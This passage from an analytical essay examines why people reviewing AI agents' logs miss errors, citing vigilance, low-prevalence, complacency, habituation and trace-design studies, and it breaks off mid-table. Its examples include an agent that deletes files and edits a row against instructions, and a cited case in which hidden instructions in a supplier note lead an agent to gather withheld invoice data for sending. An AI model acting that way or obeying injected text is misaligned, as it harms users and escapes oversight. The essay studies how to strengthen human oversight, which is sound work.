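All four theories allow for detection to decline during log reading, so the argument doesn't depend on which one is right. The theories differ more on what would stop the decline. If a reviewer spent a break answering difficult messages, for instance, the opportunity-cost model would predict a recovery, while depletion theory would predict little or none. Nobody appears to have tested this with people reading agent logs.

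### A clock watch and an agent log compared

The third premise depends on how similar the two tasks are. The table compares Mackworth's clock with a finished log.

| | Clock watch | Finished agent log | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | The pointer moves once a second whether or not the watcher is ready | The reader decides how long each step stays in view | Weakens it |
| Rarity | At most one movement in a hundred is a signal | Two of 98 actions mattered in the log with the renamed account | Strengthens it |
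| Clarity of the signal | Every signal is a double jump | Bad steps take many forms, and some look normal | Depends on the step |
| Memory load | The usual size of a jump | The request, later instructions and results from many steps back | Strengthens it, if memory load makes the decline worse |
| Meaning | None | The steps form a connected account of a job | Probably weakens it |
| Freedom to reread | None, since a missed jump is gone | Complete | Weakens it |

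Rarity is the closest match to log reading. Memory load is a more doubtful match. Reading a log clearly requires more memory than watching a clock, but researchers disagree about whether this matters. Helton and Russell expect a larger decrement when a task places greater demands on memory, and *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites supporting experiments. In one, accuracy fell more over time when people had to remember locations than when they had to remember other things. In another set, performance declined significantly when people had to remember both locations and words, compared with only one of the two. However, *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* found no larger decrement when people had to hold the standard for comparison in memory. Differences in pace might explain some of the conflict. In Parasuraman's experiments, memory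 demands reduced sensitivity mainly at a fast pace, and a log reader can choose a slow one.

Log reading may not be a vigilance task, because the reader has to work out what each step means. Hemmerich and colleagues define vigilance as monitoring for rare events with little to do in between, such as driving down a long, empty highway. They distinguish it from sustained attention, which involves continuous work on a wider range of material, such as driving through a city at rush hour. Log reading has features of both, since bad steps are rare but the reader has to understand every step to know whether it is bad.

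Steps within a log also vary in how much understanding they require. In steps 3 to 6 of the Harlow trajectory, the reader has to work out how five amounts and a credit note fit together. A reader of the 81 waiting turns in the log with the renamed account has about as little to think about as someone watching a pointer go round. The decrement should be worse in long padded stretches like this one if boredom causes it, and worse in the dense stretches if depletion does.

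Hemmerich and colleagues divide vigilance into two components. The arousal component keeps people quick to respond to something that always needs the same response. The executive component involves updating memory, deciding whether an event is a signal, and holding back when it isn't. Log reading depends mostly on the executive component, which ties it more closely to the laboratory research. Luna and colleagues got consistent results for this component, but the relationship between executive control and the arousal component, measured by how quickly people stopped a countdown, differed between their two datasets.

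Pacing and rereading remain the largest differences. These differences mostly disappear when a reviewer watches the agent live, because going back means missing what the agent does next. The third premise is therefore much easier to accept for live watching.

### Whether self-pacing prevents misses

A critic of the analogy could argue that even if attention fades during log reading, detection does not fall. Someone watching a clock misses a double jump if their attention lapses while it happens, but a log reader who loses concentration can reread the line, so the lapse might only slow them down.

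There is good evidence that controlling the pace helps. In *Age and vigilance*, a master's thesis, Mohney (1986) had 48 people aged 18 to 76 watch a row of three lights for an hour. Usually two lights flashed, and people had to press a key on the rare occasions when all three did. They worked in pairs, and one person in each pair set the pace for both, without either of them knowing it. Both therefore saw events at the same rate, but the rate suited only the person who set it. The people who set the pace had far fewer misses and false alarms. Among younger participants, this advantage grew over the hour.

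This was a simple task with lights, and detection could have declined somewhat over the hour even with fewer misses. But the matched pace makes the comparison fairly clean, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite another study that found a benefit from self-pacing.

A reader who skips a bad step misses it, so skipping doesn't help the critic's case. Slower reading helps only if the reader pays attention during the extra time, and eye-movement studies suggest that readers don't always do so. *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (Reichle et al., 2010) compared normal reading with periods when people's eyes kept moving over the text while their minds were elsewhere. In the mindless periods, each fixation (the time the eyes rest on one spot) lasted longer and depended less on which word was there. A reader can therefore linger on a line without checking it. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering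 during reading*, a meta-analysis, found two likely signs of mind-wandering, skipping more words and making fewer fixations per word. Neither result supports the idea that readers automatically compensate for lapses.

A lapse in attention slows the reader down if they notice it and reread, but can cause a miss if they don't. Suppose a reviewer takes 15 seconds to read a step and catches 80% of the bad steps they read attentively. In the second half of an hour-long session, they have 120 steps left, and their mind wanders during a quarter of the steps they look at. They reread a step whenever they notice they weren't taking it in, but their mind can wander during the rereading too.

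| Lapses the reader notices | Time for the second half | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40 minutes | 80% |
| Half | 34 minutes | 69% |
| None | 30 minutes | 60% |

Attention fades by the same amount in each row. If the reader notices every lapse, the critic is right and the reader loses only ten minutes. If the reader notices none, being able to go back doesn't help, and reading the log is no different from watching the clock in a vigilance test.

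Real readers probably fall somewhere in between. People do catch their minds wandering, and Reichle and colleagues found that eye movements were especially erratic just before they did. It is less clear whether mind-wandering readers also go back less often to repair their misunderstandings, and the meta-analysis lists this as a question for further research. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* cites evidence that the decrement occurs even when people can confirm and correct their responses. So the ability to correct mistakes isn't enough to prevent a decline, although it may well make the decline smaller. Nobody seems to have measured how many of their own lapses log readers fail to notice.

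### Hancock's objection

Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, raises a deeper problem for the second premise. He argues that the decrement is iatrogenic, meaning that the treatment itself causes the harm. Experimenters make people monitor a display they didn't choose and wouldn't otherwise watch. He sees their declining detection as a reasonable adaptation to bad conditions, not a loss of capacity, and holds the people who design such tasks responsible. He also thinks being made to pay attention partly explains why monitoring sessions are stressful.

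If Hancock is right, the decrement occurs partly because someone else imposed the task, which isn't always true of log reading. A developer whose build has failed might read her agent's log to find out why. She chose the task and can stop once she has the answer. A contractor whose employer has told him to check forty logs by the end of the day is much closer to Hancock's reluctant observer.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that the decline also appears outside the laboratory. In realistic studies of automated driving, drivers became worse at detecting critical events over time, and researchers have found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. Mohney cites an older example from factory inspection, a 1975 study by Chapman and Sinclair in which inspectors caught only about 60% of substandard chicken carcasses, and fewer as time went on.

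These examples show that the decrement also occurs outside the laboratory, but they don't refute Hancock's main point, because the inspectors and military observers had not chosen to keep watch either. Even the driver of an automated car has to supervise it because its designers left that job to a person. A better test would compare people who chose to do the monitoring with people who were ordered to do the same monitoring.

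Sharpe and colleagues suggest instead that the limits on attention may be biological. They cite research in which people's perceptual sensitivity rose and fell rhythmically during monitoring, and they note that experienced meditators, who train to control their attention, still have lapses and eventually decline. If the limits are biological, some decline should remain even when people choose the task. But the researchers concede that the evidence doesn't establish a fixed limit and that the meditation results could have other explanations.

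Hancock accepts that detection falls when people are required to monitor something, and disputes only the cause. Much log review is assigned work, so his account also gives a reason to expect a decline there. He would redesign the job before trying to improve the reviewer. Assigning a task may not be enough to cause a decline, though. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading, which is also assigned work, in which sensitivity did not fall over time.

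Some decline seems more likely than not when people are assigned to review repetitive logs for a long time without a break. The case for a decline is weaker when someone reads a log out of interest and at their own pace. The laboratory curves don't give a good estimate of the size of the decline in either case, because self-pacing could remove most of it or very little.

### Two bad steps in a longer Harlow log

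The causes of the decrement should also reduce detection of some bad steps more than others. Suppose the office worker in the Harlow example gives the agent a bigger job that covers every supplier, and the trajectory runs to 60 steps. At step 12, the worker tells the agent to leave the Birch Paper row alone because the accountant is checking it. At step 52, the agent adds up Birch Paper's invoices correctly and enters the total in that row. At step 55, it deletes the nine files from the Harlow folder. The worker requested neither step, but the deletion is obvious, while the Birch Paper entry looks like the legitimate entries for other suppliers.

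Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how differently a reader's decline would affect detection of the deletion and the Birch Paper entry. In this made-up example, the reader's impression of how bad a step is averages 0 for good steps, with a standard deviation of 1. It averages 4 for the deletion and 2 for the Birch Paper entry, if the reader still remembers the instruction. A fresh reader flags steps above 2.0. A reader who has been reading for a while wants more evidence and flags only those above 2.5. In the last row, the reader also fails to take in a tenth of the steps.

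| | Deletion caught | Birch Paper entry caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh reader | 98% | 50% |
| Higher criterion | 93% | 31% |
| Higher criterion and lapses | 84% | 28% |

The higher criterion lowers the reader's hit rate by 19 percentage points on the Birch Paper entry but only about 4 on the deletion. Lapses lower it by 9 points on the deletion and 3 on the entry, because the reader would usually have missed the entry anyway. A reader who misses an obvious deletion has therefore most likely skipped it or read it without taking it in.

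Whether a reader notices the deletion may depend on how deeply their mind has wandered. Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012), in *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*, argue that mindless reading occurs at different levels. A reader whose mind has wandered only slightly might lose track of the task but still react to the word "delete", while one in a deeper lapse might miss that word too.

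Being able to go back helps a reader catch the deletion, as long as they notice their lapse. It helps much less with the Birch Paper entry. To a reader who has forgotten the instruction, that step looks like any good one, so even when fresh they would flag it only about 2% of the time. They could find the instruction by scrolling up 40 steps, but nothing at step 52 gives them a reason to look.

A reader who spends 15 seconds on each step reaches the Birch Paper entry ten minutes after reading the instruction. They could forget the instruction in that time whether they had just started or had been reading logs all afternoon, so missing the entry is weak evidence of a vigilance decrement. Better evidence would be that readers miss such steps more often late in a session than early in one, when the same 40 steps separate the instruction from the step that breaks it.

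## Other reasons reviewers miss more as they go on

If reviewers miss steps like the Birch Paper entry more often late in a session than early on, fading attention would explain it, but so would at least four other processes. The reviewers may have learned that bad steps are rare, or stopped checking a reliable agent because they have other work to do. They may have answered so many identical prompts that they no longer read them. Or they may have come to trust the agent for good reason, in which case checking less could be the right decision.

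The right remedy depends on why a reviewer is missing more. A rest should help a reviewer whose attention has faded, but it gives one who trusts the agent no reason to trust it less.

### Learning that bad steps are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a task somewhat like airport baggage screening in which people looked for a tool among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Across 4,000 displays at 1% prevalence, they missed 41%.

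In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed common and rare kinds of target. People missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a less common kind and 52% of the rarest. A reviewer who often finds wrong sums might therefore still miss a rare unrequested deletion.

Screening images is more like reading a finished log than watching Mackworth's clock is, because an image stays in view until the screener moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief.

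Rarity on its own would make detection low throughout a session. For detection to fall, the reviewer has to discover the rarity along the way. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct "nothing here" encourages people to give up the next search a little sooner. People also want more evidence before reporting a target they don't expect, and signal detection theory gives the criterion that would minimize their total number of mistakes:

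c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

p is the share of steps the reviewer expects to be bad, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to a reviewer with a d′ of 2.71, as in the first half of the earlier worked example.

| Expected share of bad steps | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 91% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 71% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.44 | 47% | 0.3% |

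A reviewer who trains on logs full of seeded errors and then moves to real logs, where errors are rarer, could raise their criterion in line with this table and miss more errors without their attention fading. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If misses are worse, the best criterion is lower in every row, but it still rises as bad steps become rarer.

Experiments mostly support the idea that low prevalence changes the criterion rather than sensitivity. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence than at medium prevalence, while sensitivity did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.80 may be too high. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the effect as "largely,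 but not entirely" a criterion shift, since people also stop searching sooner. A reviewer who stopped sooner would leave steps of the log unread, which would also lower measured sensitivity (d′).

Laboratory results may overstate the effect for log reading, because log reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when people got feedback after every display, as they did in Wolfe and colleagues' 2005 study. Without feedback, the effect can even reverse. When people sort items into categories without a sharp boundary, and one category becomes rarer, they start putting more borderline items in it. A reviewer who has read a long stretch of clean log might likewise start to flag trivial oddities. In search tasks, however, withholding feedback has removed the usual shift without reliably reversing it.

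Letting reviewers go back might also shrink the effect. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 people look for tools and let half of them correct their previous answer by pressing a key.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. But their participants answered in under three seconds on average. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on a step should make fewer such slips, so letting reviewers correct their answers would prevent fewer misses.

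Mammogram readers, who work more slowly, also seem to miss more cancers when cancers are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases together. The miss rate was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the later reading, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011). The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since no patient's treatment depended on the later reading. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a laboratory study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

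If learned rarity is the problem, a run of frequent targets should reverse it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of several attempted remedies, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Caruso and colleagues note that people's readiness to report targets carried over into later stretches where targets were rare again. Very frequent targets can also cause the opposite error. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes research in which people who saw targets in 98% of displays raised too many false alarms.

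A rest should help much less, because it doesn't change how many targets people expect. Fleck and Mitroff's program prompted people to take a break after every 200 displays, but those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

The low-prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement are hard to separate completely, though. In Baddeley and Colquhoun's disc experiment, people's criterion rose more during the session when signals were rarer, so part of the apparent decrement may come from people learning the signal rate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If their title is right, the same lapses of attention cause both effects, and a break might help with both.

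### Complacency about a reliable agent

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people watch for failures in an automated system whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when its reliability was constant.

Boredom doesn't seem to explain the missed failures, although twenty minutes is also about when one might expect a vigilance decrement. If boredom were the cause, people should have had the most trouble when monitoring was their only task. Instead, they detected failures very efficiently in that condition, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to require both a system whose reliability stays constant and something else to attend to. It is more of a risk for a developer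 who checks on an agent between her own jobs than for a contractor who only reads logs.

A complacent reviewer may judge the steps they read as well as ever but can't flag a step they haven't looked at. The measured d′ therefore falls and c rises, as with the earlier reviewer who skipped steps.

More experience is unlikely to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, report that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that practice alone doesn't overcome it. The 1993 experiment suggests that removing the competing work or varying the system's reliability would help more.

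### Trust the agent has earned

Checking less isn't always a mistake, because reading takes time. A step is worth reading if

chance it is bad × chance the reviewer would catch it × cost of missing it > cost of reading it

Suppose a step takes 15 seconds to read and the reviewer's time is worth £24 an hour, so reading it costs 10p. The reviewer catches 80% of the bad steps they read, and each miss costs £20. If 2% of steps are bad, reading a step saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × £20, or 32p. If the agent improves until only 0.5% are bad, reading a step saves 8p, which is less than it costs, and a sensible reviewer would no longer read every step.

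The same reviewer should keep reading any step that might delete files. If missing a bad deletion costs £500, reading the step is worth £2 even at the lower error rate. This gives a way to tell earned trust from complacency, because a reviewer with well-founded trust should save effort mostly on steps where a missed error would cost little, while a complacent one might neglect the deletions too.

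A reviewer's hit rate can also fall because the agent has earned their trust, even as fewer bad steps get through. Suppose 40 of an agent's first 1,000 steps are bad and the reviewer catches 80% of them, missing eight. After the agent is updated, ten of its next 1,000 steps are bad and the reviewer catches half, missing five. The hit rate has fallen by 30 percentage points, but the user is better off because three fewer bad steps got through.

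A trusting reviewer who still reads every step would have a higher c and an unchanged d′, just like a reviewer who has learned that bad steps are rare. But trust is specific to an agent, so a reviewer relying on it should become more careful if the same steps appeared under an unfamiliar agent's name.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is a weakening response to a prompt or item that someone has seen many times. Repetition causes it, so it could affect people who don't particularly trust the agent. If the agent in the Harlow example had asked permission for every action in the longer job, the request to delete nine files would have been the 55th similar-looking permission box, and the worker might have clicked "approve" before reading it.

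Clicking without reading affects the figures in the same way as skipping steps. Changing how a prompt looks should renew reviewers' response to it. Rest may also help, since habituated responses often recover after a break from the prompt.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation among people who review AI agents' code on GitHub. They studied 11,429 reviews submitted over about seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They put each person's reviews in order and grouped them into tenths.

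| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews approving the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews requesting changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments fell by 22%. Approval showed a smaller rise between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. It rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and stayed the same for the rest. The rise was clearest for Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. For Devin, Codex and Cursor, the changes were too uncertain to rule out no change.

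The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how reading speed changed.

Approval of agents' code rose while approval of human code fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. In January 2025, people approved agents' pull requests less often than human ones from the same repositories (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, and people approved agents' code about ten points more often. In July, approval of agents' code reached 41.7%.

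Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these results best, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who were merely updating their trust would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before.

This argument isn't convincing. Reviewers have less to comment on when code has fewer faults, and those with good reason to trust an agent can reasonably inspect its work less closely. The comparison with human code is evidence against general leniency, but approval would also have risen only for agents' code if that code had improved. All four agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they concede that real improvement would make the rise in approval rational.

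Some evidence suggests that improvements in the agents did not cause the rise in approval. If updates to the agents had caused it, approval should follow the date. In models fitted separately to 343 reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had already done, while the date added little. But for any one reviewer, the date and the number of reviews rise together, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects. An agent's code could also improve as the reviewer gains experience, for instance if people learn which jobs to give it. The pull requests stayed about the same size, but size doesn't measure how many faults they contained.

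The study also covers the wrong timescale for a vigilance decrement. A person's reviews could span up to 178 days, with nights and weekends in between. The analysis orders reviews by how many the person had already done, a count that keeps rising even though time on task restarts after each break. It would not show whether reviewers missed more faults in the last hour of every working day. We also can't tell from an approval rate how many bad pull requests got through, because nobody had planted known errors.

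### Stakes, hurry and confidence

People's own accounts suggest that several of these processes operate together. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted AI output without checking it carefully. They said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, when the task didn't interest them, and when they felt confident in the AI. One described examining the AI's work at first, then leaving the rest to the AI once it seemed to be doing well.

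Much of this sounds like the earned trust described above, with people saving their effort for work that matters, but they didn't always choose to check less. One person said they might not realize they were checking less when they were really busy, and another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Twelve people's recollections can't show how common such lapses are, especially since people can't report the ones they never noticed.

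Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people each do six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code that visibly failed an automatic check for another, and code that passed the check but had a hidden defect for the third. People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five.

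Performance improved during the session, with participants fixing 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They saw their results between rounds, so they may have learned to expect hidden defects, as well as getting better at the task. The varied programming work was also much less monotonous than reading a long log, and participants judged the agent's code, not a record of its steps.

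A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this result holds up, one correct task was enough to make people relax. Fatigue seems unlikely to explain such a sudden change, and one correct task is little reason for renewed trust. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, and overall, people caught about the same share of hidden defects before and after a visible failure.

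### Telling the explanations apart

Signal detection measures alone can't identify why a reviewer misses more. Learning that problems are rare and coming to trust the agent both raise the criterion, c, and they also lower measured sensitivity, d′, if the reviewer starts leaving steps unread. Complacency, habituation and the attention lapses of a vigilance decrement also raise c and lower measured d′. A better test is to change one thing partway through a session and see whether detection recovers.

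The simplest way to distinguish a vigilance decrement from earned trust is to give reviewers a break. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour's rest, but rest gives a reviewer no new information about the agent, so it should not change earned trust. Habituation makes the result harder to interpret, because it may also partly recover with rest.

A run of bad steps should reverse the effect of learning that errors are rare, raising both hits and false alarms. It would also reduce the reviewer's trust in the agent if they thought the same agent had made the mistakes. An experimenter could avoid this by attributing the bad steps to a different agent, then measuring detection on the original agent's steps. The measurement should continue for some time, because a surprise might briefly revive a tired reviewer, as the telephone call seemed to revive Mackworth's participants.

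Taking away a reviewer's other work should reduce complacency, but it could also lead a trusting reviewer to check more, because reading would no longer take time from other tasks. A truthful warning that the agent has become less reliable would help distinguish complacency from trust.

Nobody appears to have run these tests on people reading agent logs. The table gives each explanation's predictions, assuming only one process is at work. If several are at work, any recovery would probably be partial.

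| Change during the session | Vigilance decrement | Learned rarity | Complacency | Habituation | Earned trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest break | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low | Partly recovers | Stays low |
| Run of bad steps from another agent, with feedback | Recovers briefly at most | Recovers, with more false alarms | Little change | Little change | Stays low |
| Same agent under an unfamiliar name | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers | Stays low | Recovers |
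| New layout for steps and prompts | Little change | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers | Stays low |
| No competing work | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers | Stays low | Partly recovers |
| Truthful warning that the agent now makes more mistakes | Little change | Partly recovers | Little change | Little change | Recovers |

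## How trajectory length affects detection

Those predictions assume that the logs are similar throughout a session. In practice, some logs are ten times as long as others, and a reviewer could miss more in a long log for reasons unrelated to how long they have been working.

The claim that people miss more in longer trajectories could mean at least three things. A longer trajectory may contain more bad steps, so a reviewer who catches the same share of them misses more in total. The reviewer may give each step less attention because there are more to review. Or the evidence that a step is bad may be further from that step.

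One way to separate these is to imagine adding 200 harmless steps to a 50-step log.

| Reason for missing more | Hit rate in longer logs | Effect of adding 200 harmless steps |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to miss | Stays the same | None |
| Less attention per step | Falls for bad steps of every kind | More misses |
| Evidence further away | Falls for bad steps that the reader must check against other steps | More misses if the padding separates a bad step from its evidence |

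The padding would also take time to read, so a vigilance decrement could add further misses late in the log.

### More chances to miss

Suppose that 2% of steps are bad and the reviewer catches 80% of them. The chance that any particular step is a missed bad step is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. Over n steps, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ

| Steps in the log | Average number of misses | Chance of at least one miss |
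|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 250 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

The reviewer's attention stays constant in this example, but the share of logs with a missed error rises from 10% to 63% as logs grow from 25 steps to 250. A reviewer who read ten 25-step logs would also have a 63% chance of missing at least one error, because the total number of steps is the same. A supervisor who counted the logs with a missed error might mistake the increase for an effect of fatigue.

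False alarms also increase in proportion to log length. In the first half of the earlier worked example, the reviewer flagged 3.1% of good steps. At that rate, they would raise fewer than one false alarm in a 25-step log but seven or eight in a 250-step log. If the people receiving the flags won't accept that many, the reviewer has to raise their criterion. Keeping the longer log to the same number of false alarms as the shorter one, with d′ still at 2.71, would lower the hit rate from 80% to about 49%. Nobody seems to have checked whether reviewers do this. If they do, length would lower the hit rate even for a fully rested reviewer.

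Real errors tend to cluster in certain logs, but the calculation treats every step as equally likely to be bad, whatever happened in the rest of the log. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that failed runs often contain several stretches of error, sometimes five or more, while successful runs mostly contain one or none. Clustering makes the share of logs with a miss much smaller. If a quarter of 250-step logs have 20 bad steps each and the rest have none, 2% of steps are still bad and the reviewer still misses one bad step per log on average, but only about 25% of logs contain a miss.

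The risk of error also varies by type of step. In the same data, retrieval (finding and fetching information) made up most of the trajectory but had the lowest error rate, while decision-making and finalization had the highest. A log that is long because the agent searched a lot therefore contains fewer errors for a reviewer to miss than the 2% figure implies.

Agents also repair many of their own errors. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traced 381 errors in 50 failed trajectories and found that the agent later repaired 205 of them. If missing an error matters only when the agent never repairs it, that repair rate would cut the chance of a harmful miss in the 250-step log from 63% to 37%.

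A longer log is easier to review when the reviewer only has to accept or reject the whole log, because they need to catch just one bad step. Under the original assumptions, they would wrongly accept 16% of 25-step logs that contain a bad step, but only about 1% of such 250-step logs. People seem to judge whole logs well. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether computer-use agents had completed long tasks that spanned several applications, and agreed on 89% to 99% of trajectories, depending on the agent.

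A reviewer can correctly reject a trajectory and still miss serious errors in it. For example, a reviewer who rejects the Harlow log because of the wrong total might never learn that the agent deleted nine files.

### Less attention for each step

Suppose a reviewer allows ten minutes for each log, takes 15 seconds to read a step properly, and catches 80% of the bad steps they read. They can finish a 25-step log with time to spare, but they can read only 40 steps of a 250-step log. If they picked those 40 at random, they would catch about 13% of the bad steps in the log. A sensible reviewer would choose better than that, but would still leave most of the log unread.

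Researchers who label trajectories face the same problem. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (roughly 49,000 words). Reading each one in full without guidance would have been "prohibitively slow", so Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed regions that might contain errors. Human annotators then checked each proposal and could move or discard it, but they may have been more likely to overlook errors that the model had not proposed. Wang and colleagues reasoned that nobody reads more than 200,000 characters in one pass, so they dropped seven trajectories longer than that. They used a language model to annotate the others, and it completed 96 of them within the study's budget.

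These choices show that people limit the attention they give to long logs, but not how many errors they miss as a result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closer to studying that in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Their three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions and regular screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

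In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

Participants complained that the trace was wordy and repetitive, which fits the idea that they spread their attention too thinly. But length can't explain every problem they let through. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants were also supervising two other tasks, and competing work encourages complacency even when the log is short.

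In the second study, the researchers asked people to judge finished answers using three kinds of trace summary, with the full trace available beside each one. People identified 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% when it was a short text with links to the evidence, and 65% when it was a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each kind of summary was used with a different set of tasks, so the tasks could explain some of the difference.

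The flowchart result suggests that reducing how much people read is not enough. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall approach looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that approach but omits the details where an error might be. Some participants also skipped screenshots when one piece of evidence had several, so reviewers can give individual items too little attention even when they have a summary.

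The third study compared the original trace with a redesigned one that linked the checklist to the agent's steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each version, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
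| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports the percentages, times and confidence ratings, and the counts are calculated from them. With the redesigned trace, accuracy rose four points because people rejected two fewer correct answers, not because they caught more errors. They found errors about 40 seconds faster on average, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. They were also more confident when they were wrong.

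None of the three studies varied the length of the trace, so they don't show whether people would have caught more errors in a shorter one. People often miss errors even when there is little to read. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people left most of the hidden defects unfixed, although each task involved only a short piece of code.

### Evidence further from the bad step

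*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a trajectory in which an error survived several checks. An agent planning a trip recorded nightly accommodation prices as if they covered the whole two-night stay. Later steps checked the plan, and one corrected a different mistake in the food and activities budget, but the accommodation cost stayed wrong. A reader who started with the final budget would find figures that agreed with one another, and would have to go back to where the agent recorded the prices to see the problem.

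In the 1,140 failed trajectories that Zhang and colleagues collected, the step that introduced the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and more than 100 steps before the end in 28% of cases. Wang and colleagues found a median gap of 67% of the run between the origin of an error and its visible symptom. If that proportion held at every length, the gap would be about 17 steps in a 25-step log and 168 in a 250-step log. This is a big extrapolation, because most of their runs came from two groups with median lengths of only 9 and 33 steps.

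A longer gap should make errors harder to catch, because the reader has more to remember or search through. The best available test is an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, in a session of about 20 minutes.

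In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only an earlier step shows that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

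Twenty volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the pending action. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Another twenty saw the user's original restriction and a full chronological log, and approved 39 of 120. Their median decision took 39 seconds, compared with 16 for the first group. The extra material reduced misses here because it included the evidence the volunteers needed. A third group of twenty saw the same facts as the log group, organized around the combined effect of the pending action, and approved 29 of 120.

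The workflows had up to 12 steps. Hossain and colleagues report the number of unsafe approvals in the 12-step workflows. Subtracting it from the total gives the number in the shorter workflows.

| Unsafe requests approved | 12-step workflows | Shorter workflows |
|---|---|---|
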